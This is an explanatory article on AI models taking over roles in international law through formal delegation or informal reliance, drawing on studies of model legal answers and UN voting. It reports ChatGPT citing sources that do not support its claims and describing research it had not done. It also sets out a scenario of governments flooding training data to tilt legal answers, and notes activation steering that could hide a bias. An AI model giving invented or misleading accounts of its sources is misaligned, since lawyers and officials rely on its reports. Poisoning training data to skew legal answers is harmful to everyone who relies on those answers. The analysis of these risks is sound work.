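# Could an AI system take over roles in international law and policy, and would gradual delegation lead there?

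## Which roles are in question, and what would it mean for an AI to take one over?

International law is the body of rules that states accept as binding in their dealings with one another. Diplomats, government lawyers, judges and officials of international organisations write, interpret and apply these rules, and they often disagree about what the rules are. Some lawyers now give part of this work to language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to answer questions and draft documents. A model that can summarise a legal disagreement can also produce an answer to it, and people could come to adopt that answer much as they now adopt a court's. How plausible this is depends largely on how international law works and what the people in it do.

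### A legal order without a legislature

Most countries have a parliament that can change the law by vote, but international law does not. *The Many Paths of Change in International Law* (Krisch and Yildiz, 2023) explains why this makes change difficult. A treaty needs the consent of its parties, and major new treaties are rare, so the law changes more often when someone reads an existing rule differently. This may be a government, a court, the staff of an international organisation, an expert committee or even a private body.

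No court has general power to summon states either. The UN's principal court, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in The Hague, describes its role in its handbook (2019) as settling disputes that states submit to it and advising certain international bodies that ask. All 193 UN members belong to the Court (Associated Press, *World Court celebrates 80-year anniversary*, 2026), but they do not all recognise its jurisdiction automatically. A state can accept that jurisdiction in advance by filing a declaration, which then applies in disputes with any other state that has filed one. Iceland did so in February 2026, bringing the number of states with declarations to 75 (Karsu, *Iceland Recognizes ICJ's Compulsory Jurisdiction*, 2026).

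Even a declaration may commit a state to little. In 2023 Canada narrowed its own, requiring, among other conditions, that another state give six months' written notice before suing. *Compulsory in Name Only* (Penny, 2026) treats the change as an effective withdrawal. A state that has filed no declaration can decline a case. When Vanuatu tried in September 2026 to bring its dispute with France over two uninhabited Pacific islands to The Hague, the Court announced that it would do nothing "unless and until France consents" (Reuters, *Vanuatu tries to take island dispute with France to UN's top court*).

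Many bodies besides the ICJ have a say in international law, including specialised tribunals for trade, human rights or war crimes, arbitrators whom the parties appoint for one case, treaty bodies (committees of experts that monitor how states carry out a human rights treaty) and the secretariats of international organisations. No general hierarchy connects them. In 1995, the appeals judges of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia wrote that "every tribunal is a self-contained system" unless its founders provide otherwise (quoted in IRMCT's *Concept of jurisdiction in international law*).

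So they can and do contradict one another. For example, the ICJ and the Yugoslavia tribunal used different tests for when a state answers for the acts of an armed group it supports. In a case between Nicaragua and the United States, the ICJ required "effective control" over the group, while the tribunal accepted the looser standard of "overall control". Treaty bodies also disagree with governments. The UN Human Rights Committee holds that a state that joins a treaty with a reservation the treaty does not allow may still be bound in full, as though it had never made the reservation. The United States has argued that such a state never became a party at all. These are institutional disagreements, in which two or more bodies with standing in international law hold incompatible positions on the same question. Often nobody has the authority to end them.

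### Treaties, custom and opinio juris

A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that consent to it. Most disputes about treaties are over whether a term that the drafters chose decades ago covers a situation that has come up since.

Customary international law binds states without a signed text. The UN International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* call it "unwritten law deriving from practice accepted as law". To prove a customary rule, a lawyer must show that states generally behave in a certain way.

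The lawyer must also show why states follow the practice. Opinio juris is a state's belief that the law requires or permits the practice, and it separates law from habit. Governments roll out red carpets for visiting presidents, for example, but none of them thinks the law requires it.

The UN General Assembly's *Identification of customary international law* (2019), a resolution with the Commission's conclusions in its annex, requires separate evidence for practice and for belief. Statutes, diplomatic letters, military operations and the rulings of national courts can count as practice. Evidence of belief includes public statements made on a state's behalf and government legal opinions. Judgments of the ICJ and the writings of scholars are only "subsidiary" means of finding out what the custom is, even if lawyers often start with them.

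In practice nobody collects all this evidence. Stefan Talmon, a legal scholar quoted in *Making the Legal World* (van den Hoven, 2022), considers it practically impossible for the ICJ to examine the conduct and beliefs of almost 200 states, so in his view every customary rule rests on a selection made by the judges. This is one reason people propose using AI for customary law, because software can read far more than fifteen judges can. Reading more would help with the selection, but it would not show which of a government's many statements express a belief about the law. Wolfgang Alschner, a proponent of computational methods whom van den Hoven also cites, lists that among the unsolved problems.

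### The jobs at stake

The work of stating and making international law falls to people in quite different positions. Eight of them matter here.

| Role | A typical task |
|---|---|
| Legal adviser | Tell a minister whether a planned measure would breach a treaty |
| Treaty drafter | Write the clause on when a state may refuse to extradite a suspect |
| Negotiator | Choose what to concede in return for the right to inspect |
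| Mediator | Propose ceasefire terms to two governments that will not meet |
| Secretariat official | Condense hundreds of submissions into a background paper for delegates |
| Treaty-body expert | Judge whether a state's conduct complies with a human rights convention |
| Arbitrator | Fix the compensation that a state owes a foreign investor |
| Judge | Decide where the sea border between two states runs |

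Only arbitrators and judges can bind a party that dislikes the result. People in the other roles advise, draft and persuade, though a background paper that every delegate reads before a vote may have more influence than some judgments.

*Large Language Models and International Law*, a 2025 paper by the American law professors Deeks and Hollis, sets out five uses of language models in this kind of work.

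The first role is identifying customary international law. A legal adviser or a judge can ask a model whether a customary rule exists and get an answer within moments, drawn from more training material than the best law library holds. The second role is interpretation. Deeks and Hollis mention the word "accident" in the Warsaw Convention on air travel, which courts in several countries have had to interpret. A national judge with such a case would like to know quickly how foreign judges interpreted the word.

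A third use is helping drafters and negotiators make new law. The models that the two professors tried wrote first drafts of treaties in fifteen seconds, while the professors would have needed at least several days. Models can also show how governments judged a particular act, such as the American strike on the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani, and where their legal views converge.

The last use is to distil large collections of documents for courts and treaty bodies. One research team set out to code more than 10,000 pages that states and organisations had submitted to the ICJ for its advisory opinion on climate change. Deeks and Hollis point to Google's NotebookLM, which accepted fifty files of up to 500,000 words each and could summarise them within ten minutes. It could also go beyond summary and draft recommendations to the state under review.

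Every role in the table includes some task from this list, but that doesn't show that the models do the tasks well. Deeks and Hollis tested models only on identifying customary law and drafting treaties, and some of the sources the models gave them did not exist. They judged the models to be, at best, at the level of a junior associate or a student research assistant. But they based that estimate on a version of ChatGPT with training data up to July 2024, so the estimate is a poor guide to what current models can do.

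### Six stages of delegation

An AI's share in a role depends both on its ability and on how much of the work people leave to it. The scale below divides this delegation into six stages. The scale is this reference's own, and other writers divide delegation differently or not at all.

Suppose a government wants to bar the citizens of a neighbouring country from public housing. The convention against racial discrimination covers distinctions based on "national origin", and the minister asks the ministry's legal adviser for a memo on whether that term includes a person's current nationality. In a case that Qatar brought against the United Arab Emirates, a majority of the ICJ's judges held that it does not. The adviser also finds respectable opinion on the other side.

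1. *Finding.* The model searches for judgments, government statements and scholarly works that discuss the term, and returns a list. The adviser reads them and does everything else.
2. *Describing.* The model summarises who holds which reading and on what grounds. The adviser now works from the summary and opens the originals only where something looks odd.
3. *Weighing.* The model rates the readings: how far the Court's judgment outweighs its critics, whether the other side's arguments have been losing ground. The adviser draws the conclusion.
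4. *Recommending.* The model's draft ends with advice, for instance that the convention does not cover current nationality and the ministry may go ahead. The adviser signs it, rewrites it or throws it away.
5. *Deciding under review.* The model's answer is the ministry's legal position, subject to human review, which means that a person with authority to change the outcome examines it before it takes effect.
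6. *Deciding finally.* The ministry acts on the answer, and no official examines it first.

People can skip steps on this scale. Anyone who types the minister's question into a chatbot immediately gets something close to a recommendation, without seeing what the chatbot found or how it weighed it. When Deeks and Hollis asked ChatGPT what "national origin" means, it gave the ICJ majority's reading without citing the case. A user who did not already know the judgment could not have told what the answer was based on.

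The roles also differ in how far up the scale the job goes. A legal adviser recommends and the minister decides, so an AI could take over the adviser's role entirely without ever deciding anything. The same is true of a mediator, because the parties can refuse the mediator's proposals. For a secretariat official handling submissions, finding and describing may be most of the work. An ICJ judge is at the top of the scale, because the Court's judgments cannot be appealed. To take over that role, an AI would have to make final decisions, or decisions reviewed so lightly that the review changes nothing.

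### Formal delegation, informal reliance

In formal delegation, an institution gives an AI authority through a legal act, such as a treaty, a statute, or an arbitration agreement in which two companies promise to accept whatever sum the system calculates. This leaves a signed, dated document that usually sets some limits.

In informal reliance, officials keep all their powers but habitually adopt an AI system's recommendations. This requires no document, and no one can identify the day it began.

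Some institutions already have authority in international law without a formal mandate. Krisch and Yildiz observe that the role of an institution "is not easily reduced to formal mandates", and they give the example of the International Committee of the Red Cross, whose readings of the laws of war carry great weight although it has no power to legislate for states. Once lawyers recognise an institution as an authority, many will defer to it even where they disagree with the result. Whether they would ever treat a language model in that way is an open question, but the lack of a formal mandate would not stop them.

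Deeks and Hollis predict that users will increasingly treat the models' answers as "the law", citing automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without the checks one would apply to a person's. This is a forecast, since their experiments tested models and did not observe how practising lawyers behave.

Informal reliance on AI can also affect the law itself. Under the conclusions that the UN General Assembly circulated, only the conduct of states and, in certain cases, international organisations can contribute to custom, so a chatbot's own opinion cannot. But a government legal opinion is evidence of opinio juris, and the conclusions set no condition on how the government arrived at it. If the ministry adopts the model's memo as its official view, the memo becomes evidence of what that state believes the law is.

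Holding an office is also different from determining its outcomes. An arbitrator might read a model's draft award, find it sensible and sign it. The arbitrator holds the office, but if they would have signed a different draft just as readily, the model determined the award. Conversely, a tribunal could seat an AI as one of five members and outvote it every time. Legal bars on who may be a judge or an arbitrator restrict who can hold the office, but may do little to limit a model's influence through drafting.

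"Taking over" a role has a wide meaning here. It includes the case people picture most readily, in which states appoint an AI to a tribunal by treaty. It also includes cases where people still hold every office and no state has agreed to give an AI a role, but an AI system's answers regularly determine what those people decide.

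## When does describing a disagreement between institutions become choosing a side?

At the second stage of delegation, a model only describes a disagreement, and an official still draws the conclusion. But the description can determine much of that conclusion. One example is the disagreement between the ICJ and the Yugoslavia tribunal over when a state is responsible for the acts of an armed group it supports.

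### Two courts, two tests

In the 1980s the United States backed the contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. Nicaragua sued, claiming, among other things, that the United States was responsible for murders, torture and kidnappings by the contras. In its 1986 judgment the International Court of Justice accepted that the United States had largely financed, trained and armed the main contra force, but rejected the claim. The court held that even a decisive American role in paying the contras, choosing their targets and planning their operations was not enough, and that Nicaragua had to prove the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the abuses took place.

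The appeals judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal, the ICTY (1999), were not persuaded when they heard the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of war crimes. Some of the charges could succeed only if the war in Bosnia was international, which depended on whether the Bosnian Serb army was acting for the neighbouring Federal Republic of Yugoslavia. The judges held that a state is responsible for an organised armed group if it has "overall control" of the group. Providing money, training and weapons is not enough. The state must also help to organise, coordinate or plan the group's military actions, but it does not have to order any particular act.

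The judges gave two reasons for departing from the ICJ. First, states already answer for their own soldiers, even those who disobey orders, and an armed group with a chain of command resembles a regular army more than a hired individual. If a state could escape responsibility by leaving the last order to someone else, it could easily evade the law. Second, they argued that the ICJ's test did not match what courts and states actually did. The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, for example, had held Iran responsible for the acts of revolutionary guards without asking whether anyone had ordered those acts. The judges kept a stricter rule for lone agents and unorganised crowds, under which the state must have given specific instructions or publicly approved the act afterwards.

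Suppose a government pays and arms a rebel army across the border, and its officers help the rebel commanders plan an offensive and pick targets. During the offensive, a rebel unit takes a village and shoots its prisoners. Nobody in the government ordered the shooting or knew of it in advance. Under the effective control test, the government is not responsible for the killings, though it may have broken the law by arming the rebels. Under the overall control test, it is responsible for the killings too.

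The trial and appeals judges in the Tadić case split in this way. The trial judges applied the effective control test and found that it was not met. The appeals judges accepted the trial judges' factual findings, including that Yugoslavia kept paying the salaries of Bosnian Serb officers, but they applied the overall control test and reached the opposite result.

The ICJ replied in 2007, in its judgment in Bosnia's case under the Genocide Convention. It applied effective control again and declined to attribute the killings at Srebrenica by Bosnian Serb forces to the Yugoslav state. Morgan-Foster and Savoie (2007) report in *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention* that Serbia had violated its duty to prevent the genocide of over 7,000 Bosnian Muslims but was not liable for committing it. The ICJ objected that the tribunal had developed the overall control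 test to decide whether a conflict was international, which the ICJ considered a different issue from state responsibility. It also objected that the test would make states responsible for too much.

The tribunal had addressed the first objection in 1999, when it held that, logically, the same test must serve both purposes. So the two courts disagree about the test and about whether they were answering the same question.

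### What ChatGPT made of the dispute

Deeks and Hollis asked ChatGPT about this area of law in their experiments on custom. Its answer cited the UN International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, described both tests and called effective control the dominant one. That view is defensible, since the ICJ has adopted the test twice.

The professors then asked about the practice of states in the Global South. ChatGPT listed ten countries that supported the general rule that states answer for groups they control, including Nigeria, Indonesia and Mexico. When the professors asked for citations, it gave one source for all ten, a University of Pretoria report on protecting lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender people in Africa, although six of the countries are not in Africa. The report mentions effective control once and contains no evidence of what any of the ten states does or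 believes. When the professors pressed again, ChatGPT cited a meeting of the African Union's Peace and Security Council, but the record of that meeting mentions neither control nor state responsibility.

A lawyer who stopped after the first answer would have had a reasonable statement of the law, but would have thought it was based on a survey of state practice.

The professors also asked about the dispute over reservations that a treaty does not allow. The UN Human Rights Committee considers the reserving state bound by the whole treaty, while the United States considers it not a party at all. A middle view holds that the provision the reservation concerns does not apply between that state and any state that objects, but the rest of the treaty does. ChatGPT's answer leaned towards the Committee's view. It confirmed the American position when asked about it, but it treated the Committee's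 view and the middle view as the same.

Meta AI, the second model in the experiment, classed the United States as a persistent objector to the Committee's approach. A persistent objector is a state that has opposed a customary rule since the rule began to form and is therefore not bound by it. ChatGPT's answer was that state practice was too divided for there to be a fixed rule.

On the death penalty, both models correctly answered that custom does not prohibit it. They differed on how many states would have to abolish it for that to change:

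| Model | States that would have to abolish the death penalty |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | About 75–80% of the world's states, from all regions and legal traditions |
| Meta AI | 100–120 on one scholarly view; 50–70 on another, if they are representative enough |

With 193 UN members, ChatGPT's threshold comes to roughly 145 to 154 states. ChatGPT also listed 55 states that still used the death penalty, which leaves about 138 if all the others count as having abolished it. That is too few for ChatGPT's threshold but more than enough for either of Meta AI's. The number alone would not decide the matter, because states would also have to believe that the law requires abolition. The conclusions that the UN General Assembly circulated do not set a threshold, so the models had no rule on which to base one.

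Deeks and Hollis questioned two chatbots but did not repeat each question many times, so their results give no error rate, and they do not claim their findings are definitive. The models did well where lawyers broadly agree, as on the ban on torture. Most of the errors came in response to contested questions and requests for specific sources.

When the professors asked ChatGPT how it identified custom, it described the textbook method of looking for state practice and opinio juris. When they asked in a separate chat how it worked technically, it answered that it predicts likely words from patterns in its training and does not evaluate the evidence independently. Neither answer is good evidence of what happened inside the model, because a model can generate a description of its own method the same way it generates any other text. The first answer is more dangerous for a lawyer, though, because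 it describes research the model had not done.

### Four choices in a summary

A summary can also choose a side without containing any errors. Compare two possible summaries of the dispute over control:

- The ICJ requires effective control. It reaffirmed this in 2007 and rejected a looser test that a criminal tribunal had used to classify a conflict.
- International courts are divided. The ICJ requires effective control, but the Yugoslavia tribunal held that overall control is enough for an organised armed group, and it cited decisions of several other courts in support.

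Both summaries are accurate, and neither recommends anything. Suppose a minister wants to arm a militia abroad and asks whether the government could be responsible for the militia's crimes. A legal adviser who had read only the first summary would probably call the risk low, while one who had read only the second would probably warn the minister.

This suggests that a description chooses a side when another, equally accurate description would have led its reader to a different decision. The same text can therefore choose a side for a junior official who knows neither judgment but not for a specialist who knows both. The choice can enter a description in four places.

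A summary can favor one side through the positions it includes. The first summary leaves out the other courts that the tribunal cited, and ChatGPT dropped a position on reservations by merging it with another. A summary can also leave out what a court was deciding. ICTY's *The Prosecutor v. Dusko Tadic*, a short official summary of the case, presents overall control as a test of whether a conflict is international. IRMCT's *Internal armed forces acting on behalf of a foreign power*, an entry in the case-law database of the tribunal's successor, quotes a passage that uses the same test to attribute a group's acts to a state. A model working from the official summary would find little conflict with the ICJ, while one working from the database entry would find a direct conflict.

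A summary can choose a side by how it weighs the two institutions. The ICJ is the UN's principal court and gave its view last, but it had no power to overrule the tribunal. The word "rejected" in the first summary could suggest otherwise. Someone also has to decide how much the tribunal's evidence of practice counts against the ICJ's standing, and the law provides no formula for this.

An AI system can choose a side by calling one view "dominant", because which view is dominant depends on what one counts. Effective control is the dominant test if one counts ICJ judgments. The tribunal looked at a wider set of courts and concluded that practice favoured a looser test for organised groups. Customary law depends on what most governments believe, which neither count shows. When the professors asked ChatGPT for evidence of those beliefs, it could not provide any.

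A description can favor one side through what it offers as the default, because readers often keep whatever a text puts first or presents as normal. Deeks and Hollis asked ChatGPT to draft an extradition treaty between the United States and China. The draft barred extradition where a state had substantial grounds to believe that the real purpose was to punish someone for their race, religion or political opinions. Such clauses are somewhat unusual in American treaties. When they asked for the reason, ChatGPT cited concerns about political persecution in China. They found the clause sensible for the United States, and the UN's model extradition treaty has a similar one. But a Chinese negotiator who received this draft as a neutral starting point would first have to argue for removing a clause that reflects an American concern.

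A model could reduce these problems by stating which court held what, when and in what kind of case, and by avoiding words like "dominant" unless it can support them with a count. It cannot remove them, because any summary has to leave out parts of the judgments.

### When models treat a question as open

To describe two sides of a question, a model must first treat it as having two sides. In *Hedging and Non-Affirmation*, Javed, Yanni and colleagues (2025), a team from Google DeepMind, MIT and elsewhere, studied when models do this. They asked seven models 23 questions from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights about 205 national and ethnic groups, such as whether a given people should have the right to a fair hearing. An answer counted as hedging if it included an opposing view without strongly refuting it. Two language models, one of which was also being tested, classified the answers,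 and the team recorded a hedge only when both classified the answer as hedging.

All seven models hedged on questions about some groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro hedged at least once for 28.6% of groups, GPT-4.1 for 10.7% and Claude Opus 4.1 for 3.9%. In four of the models, the amount of hedging depended on which group the question named. The group's identity explained more of the hedging than the level of conflict in a country or whether the group had its own state.

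How much the models hedged also depended on the right in question. No model hedged on slavery or torture. The models hedged most on the right to take part in elections, and they most often failed to affirm the right to return to one's country. In one example, a model plainly affirmed that a persecuted minority should be able to return home. When asked the same about people from another country, it gave arguments for and against, including that country's security concerns. Every model hedged more when the team added "Given their history" to the questions.

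The effects are uneven, and some rest on few answers. Claude Sonnet 4 hedged for only 2.4% of the groups, or about five, so its apparent dependence on identity could come from a few responses. The evidence is much stronger for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newest of the seven models dates from August 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

Javed and colleagues treat hedging as a failure here because the declaration gives everyone the same rights. In the dispute over control, the failure would be answering confidently when courts differ. Both errors come from misjudging whether a question is settled. The study did not cover disagreements between courts, and its questions were about what rights people should have, which is not quite the same as what the law is. But it gives reason to doubt that a model will distinguish settled from disputed questions consistently across countries.

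Developers can also move the line between settled and disputed questions. Javed and colleagues reduced hedging in Mistral-7B, a small model whose internal workings are open to researchers, by adjusting its internal activity so that the group's identity had less influence. Their aim was equal treatment, but a developer with a different aim could presumably make a model treat a settled question as disputed, and users would have no easy way to notice.

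### The corruptor thesis

Deeks and Hollis sort the effects of language models on international law into four roles, including these three. As a *collaborator*, a model quickly produces summaries and first drafts for a lawyer to check. Their questions about customary international law took less than forty minutes and produced more than forty pages of material. As a *confounder*, it leads the lawyer to look for sources that are irrelevant or do not exist. Meta AI, for instance, described the ICJ's Nicaragua case as a 2001 decision of the US Supreme Court. As a *creator*, it suggests treaty clauses and negotiating ideas that its users had not thought of. For example, ChatGPT proposed that the United States could reassure China about a ban on AI in nuclear command by writing the ban into American law.

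The fourth role, *corruptor*, worries them most. This role follows from their forecast that users will treat the models' answers as the law, even where lawyers working without a model would reach a different result. If enough people do this, the common understanding of the law moves towards whatever the models produce, which depends on their training data.

Deeks and Hollis suspect that this data already tilts the answers. Non-governmental organisations and scholars publish a great deal about human rights, while governments state their legal views less often and less visibly. But governments' views count for far more in determining custom. If a model's answers follow the volume of text, they will lean towards the organisations and scholars. Deeks and Hollis admit that they lack the data to prove this, and their own results fit the suspicion only loosely. ChatGPT took its list of states with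 the death penalty from an Amnesty International report, but that is a factual count, and the Human Rights Committee is a treaty body, not a non-governmental organisation. A proper test would involve asking models about many rules on which governments and scholars disagree, then checking which side the answers favour.

Even if there is no tilt now, governments would have a reason to create one. If officials saw that models' answers were shaping people's view of the law, they could publish large amounts of material supporting their own position and wait for developers to train the next models on it. For example, a government that wants to arm militias abroad could fund hundreds of articles that present the effective control test as settled law.

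It's hard to say exactly where this becomes manipulation, since governments are supposed to state their legal views in public as evidence of opinio juris. The difference is that under the rules on custom, a state's opinion counts once however often the state publishes it, while in a training set an opinion published a thousand times might count a thousand times, especially if it appears under the names of seemingly independent authors.

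The scheme would work only if the volume of text affected a model's legal answers, developers failed to filter the material out, and lawyers relied on the answers without checking them. Deeks and Hollis describe it as a possible danger and do not report any state that has tried it. They mention one remedy, a model that the UN or another body would build on official UN documents. But they point out that states could influence that model too, through the number and content of the documents they submit.

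### Textbooks and clerks choose too

One reply is that people have always made these choices. A textbook author decides which cases to include and which view to call the better one. A judge's clerk does the same in a memo, and the judge may never read the cases the clerk left out. Deeks and Hollis acknowledge that critics have long accused judges and scholars of announcing customary rules without evidence. The Tadić judges also selected their precedents, and the ICJ did not accept their conclusion.

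This reply is right about selection, and it would be unfair to expect models to be more neutral than any lawyer has been. But models differ from lawyers in three ways.

The most obvious difference between a clerk and an AI model is scale. A clerk writes for one judge, while a popular model can answer questions from legal advisers in many ministries in the same week. A leading textbook also has many readers, but a model can write a new memo on each reader's problem.

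Clerks from different countries also have different blind spots, and in a dispute the lawyers on each side look for what the other side has missed. If both sides rely on the same model, they may miss the same things. They might then agree more easily, but their agreement would rest on a summary that nobody had challenged. It is less clear how similar different models' answers are. ChatGPT and Meta AI gave different answers about the United States and treaty reservations, so a lawyer who consults more than one model may at least learn that a question is contested.

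The most important difference is that an AI system's sources can be hidden. The ICTY listed the decisions it relied on and described each one. It noted that one of them, a European judgment on northern Cyprus, concerned a state's control over a local administration, not an armed group. Anyone who doubts the judges' conclusion can look up the cases. People also make citation mistakes. Deeks and Hollis cite the tribunal's 1995 decision on jurisdiction for the overall control test, which the appeals judges set out in 1999. A reader can catch this error because the footnote gives a title and a date.

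ChatGPT offered no evidence for its claim about ten countries until the professors asked, and what it then provided did not support the claim. Models that link each statement to a passage they have read would make it easier for readers to check such claims. But links don't show what a summary leaves out, so someone still has to search the sources independently to find omissions.

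## Which side do AI systems take when they are made to choose?

A language model can present both sides when it describes a dispute, but not when it has to vote or pick one candidate for a job. Since early 2025, several research teams have asked language models to make such choices. They have mostly used UN records, because those show what governments did when they faced the same question.

### Four models vote in the General Assembly

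Most General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, but a government's vote on them can serve as evidence of opinio juris. Chupilkin (2026), in *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, gave four models the full texts of 5,555 resolutions that the Assembly adopted between 1946 and 2025. He used only resolutions on which governments did not all vote the same way.

The models were OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and the chat model of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each model was instructed to judge the proposal only on its content and not to assume that it represented any country. The model had to reply with one word: support, abstain or oppose.

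The table shows the share of resolutions that each model supported. It separates 2,104 resolutions that the United States opposed and that China and Russia (or earlier the Soviet Union) supported. The last column follows from the other two by subtraction.

| Model | All 5,555 | The 2,104 opposed by the US, supported by China and Russia | The other 3,451 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.3% | 96.1% | about 98% |
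| Gemini | 88.5% | 83.4% | about 92% |
| Claude Sonnet | 77.8% | 65.2% | about 86% |
| DeepSeek | 37.8% | 36.1% | about 39% |

All four models supported the 2,104 resolutions in the third column less often than the rest, so the column doesn't show them siding with China and Russia against the United States. The difference is largest for Claude Sonnet, which abstained on 30% of the 2,104 and about 12% of the others. GPT-5 supported nearly every resolution, no matter who opposed it.

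High support is also common among governments. Mexico voted for 92.6% of the resolutions, Brazil for 87.5% and China for 84.8%. DeepSeek was the exception, opposing 44.8% of texts the Assembly had adopted.

Chupilkin looks at individual resolutions to see why the models so often disagree with the United States. In December 2024, for example, the Assembly adopted a resolution against an arms race in outer space by 128 votes to 50. All four models supported it. The text calls for keeping space peaceful, which few people would oppose, but it also welcomes a draft treaty that China and Russia had introduced. The United States was voting on both parts, while a model that responds mainly to the stated aim will support the resolution despite the treaty. The models also backed a resolution on the right to food that had passed by 187 votes to 2, so in that case they agreed with almost every country.

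That is an interpretation of the texts, and the experiment cannot show what inside the models produced the answers. Chupilkin suggests that the training data may contain a lot of humanitarian language, that later training may reward agreeable answers, or that models may tend not to reject official wording. The prompt included each document's UN symbol. Since a symbol such as A/RES/79/21 belongs only to an adopted resolution, a model could have recognised that the Assembly had already adopted the text.

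Researchers could separate these explanations by rewriting some resolutions to demand the opposite. If GPT-5 supported those too, its 97.3% figure would reflect its tendency to agree much more than its politics.

### Two ways to measure closeness

To compare a model with a state, Chupilkin first uses the S-score, a measure of how similarly two voters voted. Support counts as 1, abstention as 0 and opposition as −1. For each resolution one takes the difference between the model's vote *m* and the state's vote *s*, squares it, and adds up the squares over all *N* resolutions:

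S = 1 − Σ(m − s)² / 4N

Suppose a model votes 1, 1, 0, −1 on four resolutions and a state votes 1, 0, −1, −1. The differences are 0, 1, 1 and 0, and their squares add up to 2. Four times the number of votes is 16, so S = 1 − 2/16 = 0.875. S ranges from 0 for two voters who always take opposite sides to 1 for two who always agree.

The S-score is easy to check, but voting yes often raises it. A program that printed "support" for every resolution without reading it would score at least 0.848 with China over the whole period, because China supported 84.8% of them.

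The ideal-point estimate is meant to correct for this. It places every state and every model on a line, which political scientists usually interpret as a voter's attitude to the US-led international order. The method estimates these positions together with how sharply each resolution separates the two ends of the line and where along it voters switch from opposing to abstaining to supporting. A resolution that nearly everyone supports gets little weight because it provides little information about anyone's position. The Assembly also votes on near-identical texts year after year, which makes it possible to distinguish a change in a state's position from a change in the agenda.

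The two measures can give different results, as an invented example with eight routine resolutions and two divisive ones shows. The model and China support all the routine resolutions, while Russia abstains on four of them for reasons unrelated to the main divide. On the two divisive resolutions, the model and Russia abstain and China votes yes. The model's S-score is 0.95 with China and 0.90 with Russia, so China is nearer by that measure. An ideal-point estimate could place the model nearer to Russia, because it gives more weight to the divisive votes, on which the model and Russia voted the same way.

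Chupilkin's results for 2001–2025 diverge in the same way for three of the models. The table compares each model with the five permanent members of the Security Council. A higher S-score means more agreement, and a lower distance means a closer position.

| Model | Nearest by S-score | Nearest by ideal point | Distance from the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | China (0.893) | Russia (0.248) | 2.411 |
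| Claude Sonnet | China (0.838) | Russia (0.182) | 2.005 |
| Gemini | China (0.850) | Russia (0.144) | 2.269 |
| DeepSeek | France (0.657) | France (0.408) | 1.459 |

The "closest to Russia" result is less dramatic than it sounds, partly because the comparison includes only five countries. GPT-5, Gemini and Claude Sonnet score between −0.167 and 0.240 on a scale where zero is the average position, so they are near the middle of the Assembly. Russia is also near the middle on this measure, while the United States is far from it. On raw votes, GPT-5 matched Timor-Leste more closely than any other country. Chupilkin also notes that a model could be near Russia on the overall scale and still disagree sharply with it about Ukraine.

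The distance from the United States is a more robust finding. It held when Chupilkin repeated the analysis with the data and methods of the original ideal-point study, whose records end in 2012. But the finding rests on one answer per resolution, one English prompt, and only texts that the Assembly adopted. Failed drafts or newer models might give different results.

An earlier study with a different prompt and measure had produced different results. In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025) told versions of GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen to act as General Assembly delegates on 5,602 roll calls from 1946 to 2012. They measured agreement using Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement two voters would reach by chance, given how often each votes yes, so a program that always prints "support" would score zero with every country.

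On this measure, GPT disagreed with China more than the other models did. Gemini was the only one of the four that disagreed with the United States, which ranked 181st of 200 delegations in agreement with Gemini. The other three agreed with the United States slightly. The two studies gave the models different roles, covered different years and used different statistics, so it is hard to say which of these explains their different results. In both studies, DeepSeek matched real delegates least.

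### Does a model vote like its developer's country?

In Chupilkin's vote, the American and Chinese models did not take their home countries' positions, although people often assume they would. All three American models took positions far from those of the United States, and DeepSeek's were closer to France's than to China's. He concludes that a government cannot tell a model's positions from who built it.

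But the developer's country may matter more on particular topics. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on imaginary breaches of international law, such as war crimes and acts of aggression. They wrote each scenario twice, swapping the aggressor and the victim so that only the country names changed. Then they scored how differently each model treated the two versions, on a scale from 0 to 15.

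Two models from the Chinese Qwen family were much less even-handed when China was one of the countries. Their scores on those pairs were 1.63 and 2.43 points higher than on other pairs of countries in conflict or tension. For the other five models, the difference was at most 0.55. A model's positions can therefore be far from its home government's across 5,555 resolutions, and the model may still treat that government differently in a dispute the government cares about.

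### Playing a country's part

A model can also vote on behalf of a state, but this tests its knowledge of that state. It could correctly predict that France will abstain, for example, without having any view on the resolution.

*Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces UNBench, an early benchmark built from UN Security Council records for 1994–2024. Its four tasks ask a model to pick a co-sponsor for a draft resolution, vote as a given member, predict whether the Council will adopt the draft, and write the speech a delegate would give afterwards. The voting task covers 17,430 votes on 1,162 drafts. Each task compares the model's answers with the real record, so UNBench measures how well a model imitates diplomats.

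Choi, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *As Eastern Powers, I Will Veto*, used the same kind of record to look for bias. They asked four models to vote as each of the five permanent members on 66 drafts that failed between 2013 and 2024. They left out adopted resolutions because a permanent member's vote against a draft vetoes it, so no adopted resolution can have such a vote.

This table shows how often each country voted against the 66 drafts, and how often the models did so in its name, averaged over three runs.

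| Country | Real votes against | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 | Mistral Small | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 11.3 | 8.3 | 2 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 16 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 0 | 2 |
| France | 15 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Russia | 32 | 63 | 28.7 | 18.7 | 13 |
| China | 12 | 46.3 | 8.3 | 0 | 1 |

Every model greatly overstated how agreeable the three Western members were. A diplomat who used one to guess whether Washington would block a draft would too often have concluded that it would not. GPT-4o-mini also showed Russia and China as almost always opposed. Llama's total for Russia was close to the real one.

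The direction of the bias changed with the type of question. The same models that favored the United States in a role-play often named it when Choi and colleagues asked directly which of two permanent members was more irresponsible. Usually, only Russia was named more often. An institution that tested a model with one type of question would learn little about how it responds to the other.

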